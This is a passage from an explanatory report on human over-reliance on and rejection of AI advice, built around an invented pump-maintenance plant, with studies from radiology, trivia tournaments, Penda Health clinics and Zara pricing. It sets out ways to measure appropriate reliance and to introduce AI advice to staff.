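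However, the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the step-by-step version 30.4 percent of the time and the plain version 30.6 percent of the time. Those who saw the list followed its wrong first suggestion in 80 percent of such cases. The list and the reasoning were about equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference between them. These percentages come from few cases, and GPT-4 didn't make the same mistakes in each format, so the comparison is only suggestive.

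### When checking costs less than redoing the work

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and Fok and Weld proposed that an explanation helps when it makes advice easier to check than to work out from scratch. This condition could account for many of these results. A planner who doubts an unexplained recommendation has to go through months of sensor readings, repair records and complaints. A busy planner will probably accept the advice or go with a hunch instead. If the explanation points to something the planner can check in a minute, checking becomes worth the effort.

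The value of a check, compared with simply following the tool, depends on more than the time it takes:

value of a check = L × [p × d − (1 − p) × f] − c.

L is the cost of a wrong decision, p is the chance that the tool is wrong, and c is the cost of the check. The check exposes a share d of the tool's mistakes but also leads the planner to reject a share f of the tool's correct recommendations.

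In the silent trial at the pump plant, the tool was wrong 15 percent of the time, and an error costs €2,000 on average. A check that exposed half of the tool's mistakes and never led a planner to reject good advice would be worth €150 per recommendation, less the cost of the planner's time. But if the check also led planners to reject 9 percent of the correct recommendations, it would lose slightly more money than it saved, even if it took no time. Because correct recommendations far outnumber mistakes, wrongly rejecting even a small share of them cancels out the benefit. The more accurate the tool is, the smaller that share has to be for the check to be worthwhile.

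This is roughly what went wrong with the misplaced boxes in the chocolate experiment. Looking inside a box took little time, but it showed only whether that bar was cracked, and people had to decide whether any of the 81 bars was. When the box marked an intact bar, some people concluded that none of the bars was cracked. So a check has to be easy to do, and it also has to test the recommendation itself.

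The condition fits the Siemens result well, because the workers could compare the highlighted spot with a reference picture. It also fits the radiologists' results. A heatmap showed them where to look, but deciding whether a shadow was a lesion took as much expertise as before, and they became no better at overruling the software's mistakes. Allocators at Tapestry had no quick way to check a forecast, so the condition correctly predicts that understanding the model wouldn't help them. But it doesn't explain why they did worse, so DeStefano and colleagues' account of overconfidence is still needed.

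Haag's finding that no type of explanation was clearly better than the others is also what the condition would predict, because how easy a feature attribution is to check depends on the task. "Vibration has doubled" is easy to check on a pump, but a loan officer can't check "income lowered the score" against anything in the world. However, once the results of a study are known, it is easy to judge how hard the checking was in a way that fits them. Haag didn't rate the studies on how easy the explanations were to check, so the meta-analysis can't confirm the prediction.

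*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a trivia tournament in which teams drawn from 23 experienced players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The players had just heard the question, so they could check a cited clue almost immediately.

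This supports the condition only weakly, because the researchers didn't assign explanations at random and the systems that cited clues may have been more convincing for other reasons. The tournament also showed that an explanation can look checkable without anyone checking it. Players put more trust in explanations that contained quotations, but coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were better signs of a correct answer.

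Koch cites a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Explanations helped people judge when to hand a task to the AI if they made it easy to see how the model's reasoning differed from the person's own. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain diagnosis. This is harder to reconcile with the other results, because step-by-step reasoning should be easier to check. One possible reason is that the radiologists could check whether each step was plausible but not whether GPT-4 had read the scan correctly.

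None of these recent studies varied the effort needed to check an explanation while keeping everything else the same, so the condition remains a promising hypothesis. The pump plant could test it with stored cases from the silent trial. Planners would see the same recommendations with reasons of equal length, but only some of the reasons would name a reading they could look up and compare with a second sensor. If the hypothesis is right, planners should reject more of the tool's mistakes when the reasons name such a reading, without rejecting more of its good advice.

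Even when a tool gives reasons that are easy to check, users can overlook the failures it misses. If the reason is "Vibration has risen from 3 to 7 mm/s", a planner can send someone to the pump with a handheld meter, which takes a few minutes and would expose a loose sensor. A recommendation to leave a pump alone is much harder to check because the screen shows no suspicious reading. Similarly, in the chocolate experiment, no box appeared when the AI missed a crack, and people overlooked about half of those cracks. Missed failures cost the pump plant far more than needless inspections, so the tool's explanations are least likely to expose its most expensive mistakes.

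## Measuring whether people rely on the tool appropriately

Once planners at the invented plant can see the tool's advice, managers need to know whether the planners follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Trust scores from a questionnaire and the share of recommendations that planners accept are both easy to collect, but neither measures this.

### Trust scores and acceptance rates

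People's reports of their own reliance only loosely match what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Even if self-reports matched behaviour perfectly, they would not show whether the advice was correct.

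Trust can also improve some decisions while worsening others. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. People who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to change a wrong answer when the AI was right. They were also slightly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. A rise in the planners' average trust score could therefore mean more right decisions or fewer.

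Acceptance rates at least record behaviour, but they don't show which recommendations people accept. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which seven of ten yes-or-no recommendations are correct and a person accepts seven. If the person accepts the seven correct ones and overrules the rest, all ten decisions are right. If the person accepts the three wrong ones and overrules three correct ones, only four are right. Accuracy can therefore range from 40 to 100 percent at the same 70 percent acceptance rate.

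Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that used behaviour to measure appropriate reliance, and sorted them by how they defined it. Ten used the "traditional" view, which compares the final decision with the advice. Ten used the "appropriateness" view, which also accounts for what the person would have decided alone. The other two used the "dominance" view, which measures whether the AI's influence on the person's first answer helped or hurt.

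The choice of view matters when the tool and the planners usually agree. In the silent trial, both were right 680 times. Under the traditional view, all 680 count as planners following good advice, although they would have made the same decisions without it. The 50 cases in which both were wrong count as over-reliance, although the advice changed nobody's mind.

Participants were laypeople or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. Researchers have therefore rarely used these measures with people like the planners, who know the work and are affected by the results. The plant can use the formulas, but it has little reason to treat typical scores from these experiments as targets.

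### Two measures that need a first answer

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the two measures behind the appropriateness view. In plain terms, they are:

switching share = times the person switched to the tool's right answer ÷ cases in which only the tool was right

holding share = times the person kept their own right answer ÷ cases in which only the person was right

A low switching share indicates under-reliance, and a low holding share indicates over-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the tool agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgment the person relied on in those cases.

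A change to the tool can improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. A combined score can hide this kind of problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people more likely to accept advice, but there was no sign that people got better at spotting mistakes.

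To calculate either share, the plant needs to know what each planner decided before seeing the advice. The silent trial provided that automatically, but in the walk stage someone has to ask for it. If a first answer takes five minutes, collecting 1,000 a year takes about 83 hours.

Asking planners for their own answer first also changes how they work. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the switching share in their experiment, which was 30 percent without explanations and 39 percent with them. Answering first can also reduce over-reliance, so planners may keep their own answers more often during the measurement than in routine use. Alternatively, planners who know that advice is coming may not take the first answer seriously. The plant can partly check for this by comparing first answers with those from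 the silent trial, when planners were right 78 percent of the time. If their first answers are now much worse, they are probably rushing them or getting out of practice.

One compromise is to ask planners for a first answer in a random fifth of decisions. The plant can then compare final decisions in that sample with those in the rest. If planners accept the advice much less often when they have answered first, the measurement is affecting their behaviour. However, a year's sample would contain only about 20 cases in which the planner was right and the tool was wrong.

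### The crew that agrees less does better

Suppose two crews of planners each face the same 1,000 decisions as in the silent trial, and leave their answer unchanged whenever the tool agrees with it:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when only the tool was right | 119 of 170 (70%) | 153 of 170 (90%) |
| Held firm when only the planners were right | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
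| Followed the tool in disagreements | 159 of 270 (59%) | 243 of 270 (90%) |
| Right decisions | 680 + 119 + 60 = 859 | 680 + 153 + 10 = 843 |
| Net yearly return | €98,000 | €66,000 |

Crew A makes 16 more correct decisions a year than crew B, worth €32,000 at €2,000 each. A manager who looked only at acceptance would still prefer crew B.

Both crews do better than the 780 right decisions that planners made alone, and both more than cover the tool's cost. A harder test is whether they do better than the tool, which would have been right 850 times if the planners had always followed it. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for this:

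holding share × cases where only the person was right > (1 − switching share) × cases where only the tool was right.

The left side is the number of the tool's mistakes that people correct, and the right side is the number of good recommendations they reject. Crew A corrects 60 mistakes and rejects 51 good recommendations, so it makes nine more right decisions than the tool would have made alone. Crew B corrects 10 and rejects 17, so it makes seven fewer. The plant would earn €14,000 more by always following the tool than by having crew B review its advice, even before paying for the planners' time.

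Crew B follows the tool in 90 percent of disagreements when the tool is right and in 90 percent when it is wrong. It could have got the same result by overruling the tool at random in one disagreement out of ten. Its planners may be thinking hard about each pump, but their decisions show no ability to tell good advice from bad.

The comparison between the crews depends on treating all errors as equally costly. Crew B accepted 34 correct recommendations that crew A rejected, while crew A avoided 50 of the tool's mistakes that crew B followed. A missed failure costs €8,000 and a needless inspection costs €500. Crew B would therefore save more money than crew A if two of those 34 cases were failures and all the other cases in both groups involved needless inspections. The plant should calculate both shares separately for each type of error.

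### Why a short pilot can't measure over-reliance

A pilot of 90 decisions would take the plant about five weeks. If the mix of cases matched the silent trial, only the tool would be right in about 15 and only the planner in about nine. The holding share would be calculated from those nine cases. If planners held firm in five, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 21 to 86 percent.

Nine cases would probably be enough to distinguish crew A from crew B, because B hardly ever holds firm. But most real questions involve smaller differences. At crew A's switching share, planners need to hold firm in more than 51 percent of cases to improve on the tool. Distinguishing a true share of 60 percent from 51 percent would take about 240 such cases, or more than two years of decisions. Even after a year, crew A's lead of nine over the tool would have a margin of error of about 21.

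The more accurate the tool is, the harder it is to measure whether planners catch its mistakes, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. If planners never follow bad advice during a pilot, the tool may have given very little of it. The plant can report the number of cases beside each percentage, so that readers can see when 56 percent means only five cases out of nine.

### Planting errors on purpose

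The plant could put a few wrong recommendations into the list and see whether planners catch them, instead of waiting for the tool to make mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted how well they did when undercover testers carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

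Measuring it took many images, however. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues treat 0.7 as a minimum. When a score has consequences for an individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which would take about 170 and 390 images per screener by the formula they used.

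The pump plant couldn't include that many planted errors for each planner without filling the list with false advice. At the airport's rate of about 3 percent of bags, a 90-decision pilot would contain two or three. Planting errors in live work could therefore add something to a long measurement of the whole group, but it can't make up for a short one.

A group average can also hide large differences between people. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested 199 people with a chatbot designed to answer three of six trivia questions wrongly. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and some checked everything while others checked nothing. A holding share of 60 percent could similarly come from some planners who catch nearly every mistake and others who catch almost none.

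Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that rarely appeared among Ls. Students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained one. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the extra trials. Planners who repeatedly see planted loose-sensor errors may therefore get better at catching loose sensors but not failing seals. That is useful training, but their catch rate on planted errors would overestimate how many of the tool's natural mistakes they catch.

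The ethical difficulty is greater for pumps than for bags. An airport's fake bomb exists only on the screen, so nobody is in danger if the screener misses it. When the screener does report it, the system removes the image and the screener examines the bag again. But if the plant falsely tells a planner to leave a faulty pump alone, the pump may fail. The plant could insert only recommendations for needless inspections and have an engineer cancel each one before anybody opens the pump. This is much safer, but it leaves out missed failures, which are the expensive errors. After a false all-clear, the engineer would have to put the pump back on the plan the same day. The plant shouldn't use false all-clears at all for pumps that carry acid, because one forgotten correction could injure someone.

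If planners discovered that managers had secretly fed them false advice, they would have good reason to distrust both the managers and the tool. Screeners at the airport knew about the projected images and learned at once whether a threat they had reported was one of them. The plant should likewise tell planners that some advice will be false and reveal each case soon afterwards. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but with so few planted errors, planners' scores would mostly reflect luck. Planners will be more watchful after the announcement, so the plant should treat the result as an optimistic estimate.

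Replaying stored cases from the silent trial avoids most of these difficulties. The plant already has the planners' unaided decisions for those cases, and it puts no pump at risk by including many of the 100 that only the planners got right. It should also include plenty of cases where the tool was right, or planners will quickly learn to reject everything it recommends. The replay is still a test, and planners may remember how some cases ended, so they will probably score better than they would on a busy workday.

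### Separating poor discrimination from the wrong level of reliance

A crew can lose money because it follows the tool too often or too rarely, or because it follows it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses by comparing what people achieve with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve. The comparison uses four scores:

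- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the tool and never following it.
- The benchmark, R, is the expected score of someone who makes the best possible use of all the available information to choose between the two answers in each case.
- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the best score possible for someone who follows the tool in the same share of disagreements as the real person.
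- The actual score is B.

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀).

For the pump plant, the baseline is 850. The most generous benchmark is 950, which assumes that planners have enough information to identify every case in which only one side is right. To reach it, a crew would have to follow the tool in 170 of the 270 disagreements, or 63 percent. Crew A followed it in 159, which is slightly too few. If it had chosen those 159 perfectly, it would have scored 939, so its reliance loss is 11 percent. Its discrimination loss is 80 percent. Crew B followed the tool in 243 disagreements and could have scored at most 877, so its reliance loss is 73 percent. Its discrimination loss is 34 percent.

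Crew B has no ability to discriminate, so it is no better at this than crew A, but it overrules the tool so rarely that this lowers its score only a little beyond the loss from over-reliance. Following the tool less would not help by itself. If crew B cut its following rate to 63 percent and still chose at random, its expected score would fall from 843 to about 824. Without better discrimination, it would do best to follow the tool every time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attempt to reduce one loss will probably affect the other, and the pump figures show how large that effect can be.

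The method can still help identify the source of a large loss. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people follow the AI too readily. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it too often, but found that this accounted for little of their loss. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. These people needed help recognising the kinds of question on which the AI tended to fail, and a general warning to be more sceptical would have done little for them.

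In another experiment they reanalysed, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, so people could hardly have improved on the AI however well they used its advice. The pump plant can check for this before it measures anything. Its benchmark exceeds its baseline by 100 decisions, worth up to €200,000 a year, so good judgment could improve its results.

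That gap may be too large. If planners have no way to tell 40 of the tool's mistakes from its good advice, the benchmark falls to 910 and the possible gain to 60 decisions. Guo and colleagues face the same problem, because treating every case as unique overstates what an ideal person could know, so they check their conclusions with a lower estimate that groups similar cases. Their framework also requires people to answer before seeing the tool's advice. In the one experiment they examined that compared this with showing the advice from the start, answering first brought people closer to the right level of reliance but made them slightly worse at telling when to rely on the tool.

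### Whether trust is the wrong goal

All these measures assume that good decision-making means relying on the tool as much as it deserves. Benk and Sokol argue that this assumption can hide the decision that matters most. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. A tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. A reliance measure would count this as a success because the hiker followed correct advice. But the hiker might have done better to wait or turn back, options that the tool's recommendation didn't address.

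Benk and Sokol conclude that following advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can also adopt a fixed rule or proceed in small steps, and they have to choose a strategy before it makes sense to ask how far to trust a tool. They accept that the framework of Guo and colleagues works well, but only when the goals and options are settled. They would rather have people and AI systems work out together what the problem is and what remains uncertain.

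The criticism has less force at the pump plant because its goals and options are mostly settled. Benk and Sokol also admit that it is hard to judge decisions by the process behind them, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success. The plant also has a practical reason to keep counting outcomes, because Crew B might discuss every pump thoroughly and still, by following the tool, make 90 mistakes that its planners would have avoided alone. The plant can use these measures without making trust a goal. It can aim for higher switching and holding shares, however the planners feel about the tool.

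The criticism does apply in one respect, because the method allows only two answers, "inspect" and "leave alone". A planner who doubts a warning might start the standby pump and send someone to check the original pump with a handheld meter. That could be better than either answer, but neither share counts it. The plant should let planners record "neither" and say what they did instead. If many of these records involve one type of pump, "inspect" or "leave alone" is probably the wrong choice to give planners for that type.

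## Introducing the advice and correcting over-reliance and rejection

When planners at the invented plant first see the tool's list, some may ignore it and others may follow it without much thought. How the plant introduces the advice affects both problems, and the plant needs records from the first day to tell which one it has.

### The first weeks

The plant has to decide who sees the advice first. DiMe's *Deploy with confidence*, a guide for hospitals that adopt AI tools, compares starting with a small group to starting with everyone at once. With a small group, an unforeseen fault affects fewer people, and the organisation can improve its training before the others take it. DiMe recommends starting with everyone only if the tool is simple, the need is urgent and the organisation is well prepared.

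Volunteers are the easiest group to start with, but they probably like the tool already, so their results are a poor guide to how their colleagues will treat it. The plant could have two volunteers spend two weeks looking for practical faults, such as a list that loads slowly. It could then randomly choose half of the planners to see the advice next, while the tool continues to run silently for the rest.

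Training should cover the failures that the silent trial revealed. Planners can go through some of the 100 cases that only they got right, such as those with a loose sensor, and some of the 170 that only the tool got right. They should also be told that the tool was wrong 150 times in 1,000, or about three times a week, so that its first mistake doesn't surprise them. Teaching them the model's formula is probably less useful, since allocators at Tapestry who understood a simple model still overruled good advice. DiMe also wants training to explain what to do when the tool contradicts the user's judgement. At the plant, the rule might be that the planner decides, but has someone take a reading with a handheld meter before overruling a flag on a pump that carries acid.

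For a random fifth of decisions, planners can write down their own choice before they see the advice, as the previous section suggested.

When planners override the tool, they should record why. To keep this to a few seconds, they could choose from a short list: they have information the sensors don't capture, they doubt a reading, the crew lacks time or parts, or another reason. The software can add the tool's estimate and whether the planner opened the explanation, and the crew can add what it found. Crew A from the previous section would fill in about two of these records a week.

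If only overrides require a reason, planners may accept doubtful advice to avoid the form. The plant can reduce this pressure by also asking for a reason after a random sample of acceptances. After some months, the records will show which reasons tend to be good. For example, planners may usually be right when they cite a grinding noise and wrong when they cite a recent rebuild.

### Penda Health

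In 2025 Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, showed advice from a language model to half of its clinicians and hid it from the others. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the rollout and its results. Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, checked clinicians' notes for mistakes and omissions using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

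An earlier version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The 2025 version ran automatically. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell that clinicians could choose to open, or a red pop-up that they had to acknowledge. They could leave their decision unchanged even after a red alert.

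Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first checked the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. The final version checked each part of the notes as soon as the clinician finished typing it. Clinicians therefore recorded their own judgement before seeing the advice, without an extra step, and could still change it before telling the patient.

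The rollout lasted from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and covered 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose which clinicians in each clinic would see the alerts and ran the tool in shadow mode for the rest. To measure the response, it counted visits "left in red", in which the tool's last check of some part of the notes still gave a red alert.

In the first month, clinicians had training but little further encouragement. At the start, both groups left 35 to 40 percent of visits in red, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that one cause was slow software. It had slowed down as more people used it, and its feedback arrived too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, Penda also had respected colleagues coach the others, and it told clinicians their own left-in-red rates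 and how they ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40 percent among those who didn't.

Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. They found fewer errors among those who had:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
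|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

From March, the alerts prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Korom and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the coaching and feedback. But the software was also faster by then and the clinicians had more practice, so the study can't separate these causes.

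Visits with alerts also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without. The physicians judged written notes, and clinicians with alerts wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The left-in-red rate has the same weakness as any acceptance rate, because a clinician who accepted every alert would rank higher than one who rejected only the wrong ones. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment and in 34 percent of those that ended with a green tick. The alerts were therefore informative, but in about a third of the visits left in red the physicians found no treatment error, so the clinician may have been right to reject the alert.

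The rate also doesn't show whether clinicians rejected an alert or never saw it. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. Penda couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the software didn't yet record acknowledgements. The pump plant should therefore record from the start whether each recommendation appeared on the planner's screen.

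Four days after the first study ended, a randomised trial began at Penda to test whether the tool helped patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. Failures included persistent symptoms and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

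Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a small improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

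The tool again improved the notes. A panel of Kenyan family doctors more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had the tool. The trial may understate the effect on clinicians, because some in the comparison group had probably used the tool in the first study and learned from it.

In this trial, Penda added no incentives to follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5 percent of the alerts fully and 57.3 percent partly, and didn't follow the other 23.2 percent. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28 percent of cases. This is better evidence of under-reliance than the left-in-red rate, because the panel's doctors judged both the advice and the response.

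However, appropriate advice isn't always useful. According to Michigan Public, the tool's recommendations are rarely wrong, but Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, finds them helpful about half the time. Busy clinicians may stop reading alerts that mostly repeat what they already know.

### Why people reject good advice

People may also reject a tool because they have seen it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People who had watched the algorithm work were especially reluctant to use it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The pump planners will see mistakes within days, so a tool that is right more often than they are could still lose their confidence.

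People may be less likely to reject advice if they can adjust it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants in three studies were paid for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The pump plant could let planners move a recommended inspection by a day or two instead of making them accept or reject it. This is worthwhile only if the changes do less harm than rejection would. A two-day delay probably matters little for a slowly wearing bearing, but it could be dangerous for a leaking seal on an acid pump.

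An AI's early mistakes may be especially damaging to users' trust. In the trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, AI teammates could answer some questions on their own, and teams could mute them to prevent this. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. Compared with the best possible timing, teams muted too late in 73 percent of cases and too early in 18 percent. When they muted too early, it was by about ten questions on average in a game of 20, and the researchers suspect that early drops in accuracy were the reason.

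The teams knew nothing about their AI teammates at first, so they had to judge them from only a few answers. The pump planners can start with a record of 1,000 decisions. The plant could also introduce the tool on bearings first, where it does well, to make a good first impression. But planners might then trust it too much on seals, unless the training shows them separate results for each type of fault.

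Managers at the fashion retailer Zara seem to have rejected advice mainly because they were still pursuing an older goal. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a tool that recommended price cuts during clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Yet in the winter 2010 sale, managers of countries where Zara owned the shops followed only 61.0 percent of its recommendations, and managers of franchise countries followed 46.4 percent.

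Before they had the tool, managers usually cut a price if the stock wouldn't otherwise sell out by the end of the sale. They also cut prices to merge two price groups, which left them fewer prices to set. The tool was instead designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Managers kept using the old rule. The longer the stock would take to sell out, the more likely they were to depart from the recommendation. The median price cut the tool recommended in a week was zero, while the median managers chose was about 20 percent.

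When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own shops departed from the advice more often, while franchise managers departed from it slightly less often. Overloaded people may fall back on an old habit or accept whatever the tool recommends.

Zara changed the screen twice to draw attention to revenue. In summer 2011 it added a measure of the revenue each manager had earned, which had no clear effect. A year later it added the manager's result from the same week of the previous year next to that measure. The share of advice that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share followed by managers of Zara's own shops. The first measure may have had little effect because managers had nothing to compare it with.

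Because Zara changed every manager's screen at once, this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give. The quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least raised their rate of following it by 15.3 points, while the quarter who had followed it most lowered theirs by 4.7. Some of that pattern could be chance, since people with extreme results in one season often have more ordinary ones in the next.

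A higher acceptance rate was a reasonable goal at Zara because the pilot had shown that the tool increased revenue. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) also reports that managers who departed from the advice more often earned less revenue. This is weaker evidence than the pilot because the managers worked in different countries, where sales could differ for many other reasons.

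Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite a consumer electronics retailer, described by Fisher and Raman (2010), whose experts were overriding a stock-planning tool more than 80 percent of the time after a year. Fisher and Raman blame the company for concentrating on its forecasts and paying too little attention to managers' behavior. But the rate alone doesn't show that the experts were wrong. In several other studies that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite, developers found out why people were departing from the advice and used those reasons to improve the algorithm. The retailer would have needed to know the reason for each override and its result before deciding whether to retrain its staff or repair its tool.

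### Making people think before they accept advice

People don't always distrust algorithms. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite experiments in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when the algorithm was wrong.

One remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they can accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs in which people had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or give their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

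Later evidence on answering before seeing the advice is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that it improved people's level of reliance but not their discrimination. The teams that Gor and colleagues studied gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7 percent of the time, but every team answered first, so there was no comparison to measure how much that helped. Answering first may also make people defend their mistakes. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5 percent of the time.

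At €60 an hour, the 83 hours needed for 1,000 first answers at the pump plant would cost about €5,000 a year. Avoiding three errors would more than cover that. The larger risks are annoying the planners and making them reject good advice.

Suppose the prompt makes planners keep their own choice ten percentage points more often across all disagreements with the tool. They would catch 10 more of the tool's mistakes but also reject 17 more of its correct recommendations, because the tool is right in most disagreements. The plant would lose €14,000 a year, not counting the cost of the planners' time.

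The prompt would do better if the plant used it only where the tool is weak. Suppose the silent trial shows that the tool does badly on pumps with old sensors:

| | Both right | Only the tool right | Only the planner right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 decisions, old sensors | 90 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 800 decisions, other pumps | 590 | 150 | 40 | 20 |

For the pumps with old sensors, the same ten-point change would lead planners to catch six more mistakes and reject two more correct recommendations. That is worth €8,000 a year and takes about 17 hours of planners' time, which costs €1,000. It would also annoy the planners less, because they would have to answer first in only a fifth of their decisions.

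### Displaying confidence and withholding weak advice

Another remedy is to show how confident the tool is in each recommendation. A confidence score takes almost no time to read, but it can mislead people if it doesn't match how often the tool is right. When humans and AI systems disagreed in the tournament, the AI's reported confidence was barely better than chance at showing who was right. Teams that based a decision on the scores were right 52.3 percent of the time. One system was 93 percent confident that carbon is the element midway between boron and fluorine, though the answer is nitrogen.

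Different developers had built the 16 AI systems, so a score of 90 percent might not mean the same thing from one system to another. But even a single tool with accurate scores can mislead people who disagree with it. The pump tool was right in 85 percent of all cases and in 93 percent of those where it agreed with the planner, but in only 63 percent (170 of 270) of those where they disagreed. A planner who disagrees with the tool and sees "85 percent" would therefore trust it too much. The plant should show how often the tool has been right in similar disagreements, if it has enough cases to calculate that.

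The plant could also withhold the tool's weakest advice. On the pumps with old sensors, planners alone were right in 150 of 200 cases and the tool in only 110. If the plant hid those recommendations, and each crew switched and held firm at the same rates for both groups of pumps, Crew B, which follows the tool almost every time, would make 879 right decisions instead of 843, a gain worth €72,000 a year. Crew A already catches many of the tool's mistakes, so it would improve only from 859 to 869. Withholding weak advice therefore helps most where people over-rely on the tool, and it requires no extra effort from them.

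The drawback is that planners would no longer see the tool's advice in the 20 cases where only the tool was right. If several of those were failures costing €8,000 each, the plant might do better to show the advice with a warning. The plant should also test the rule on new cases, because weak results for a group of pumps in one trial may be partly due to chance.

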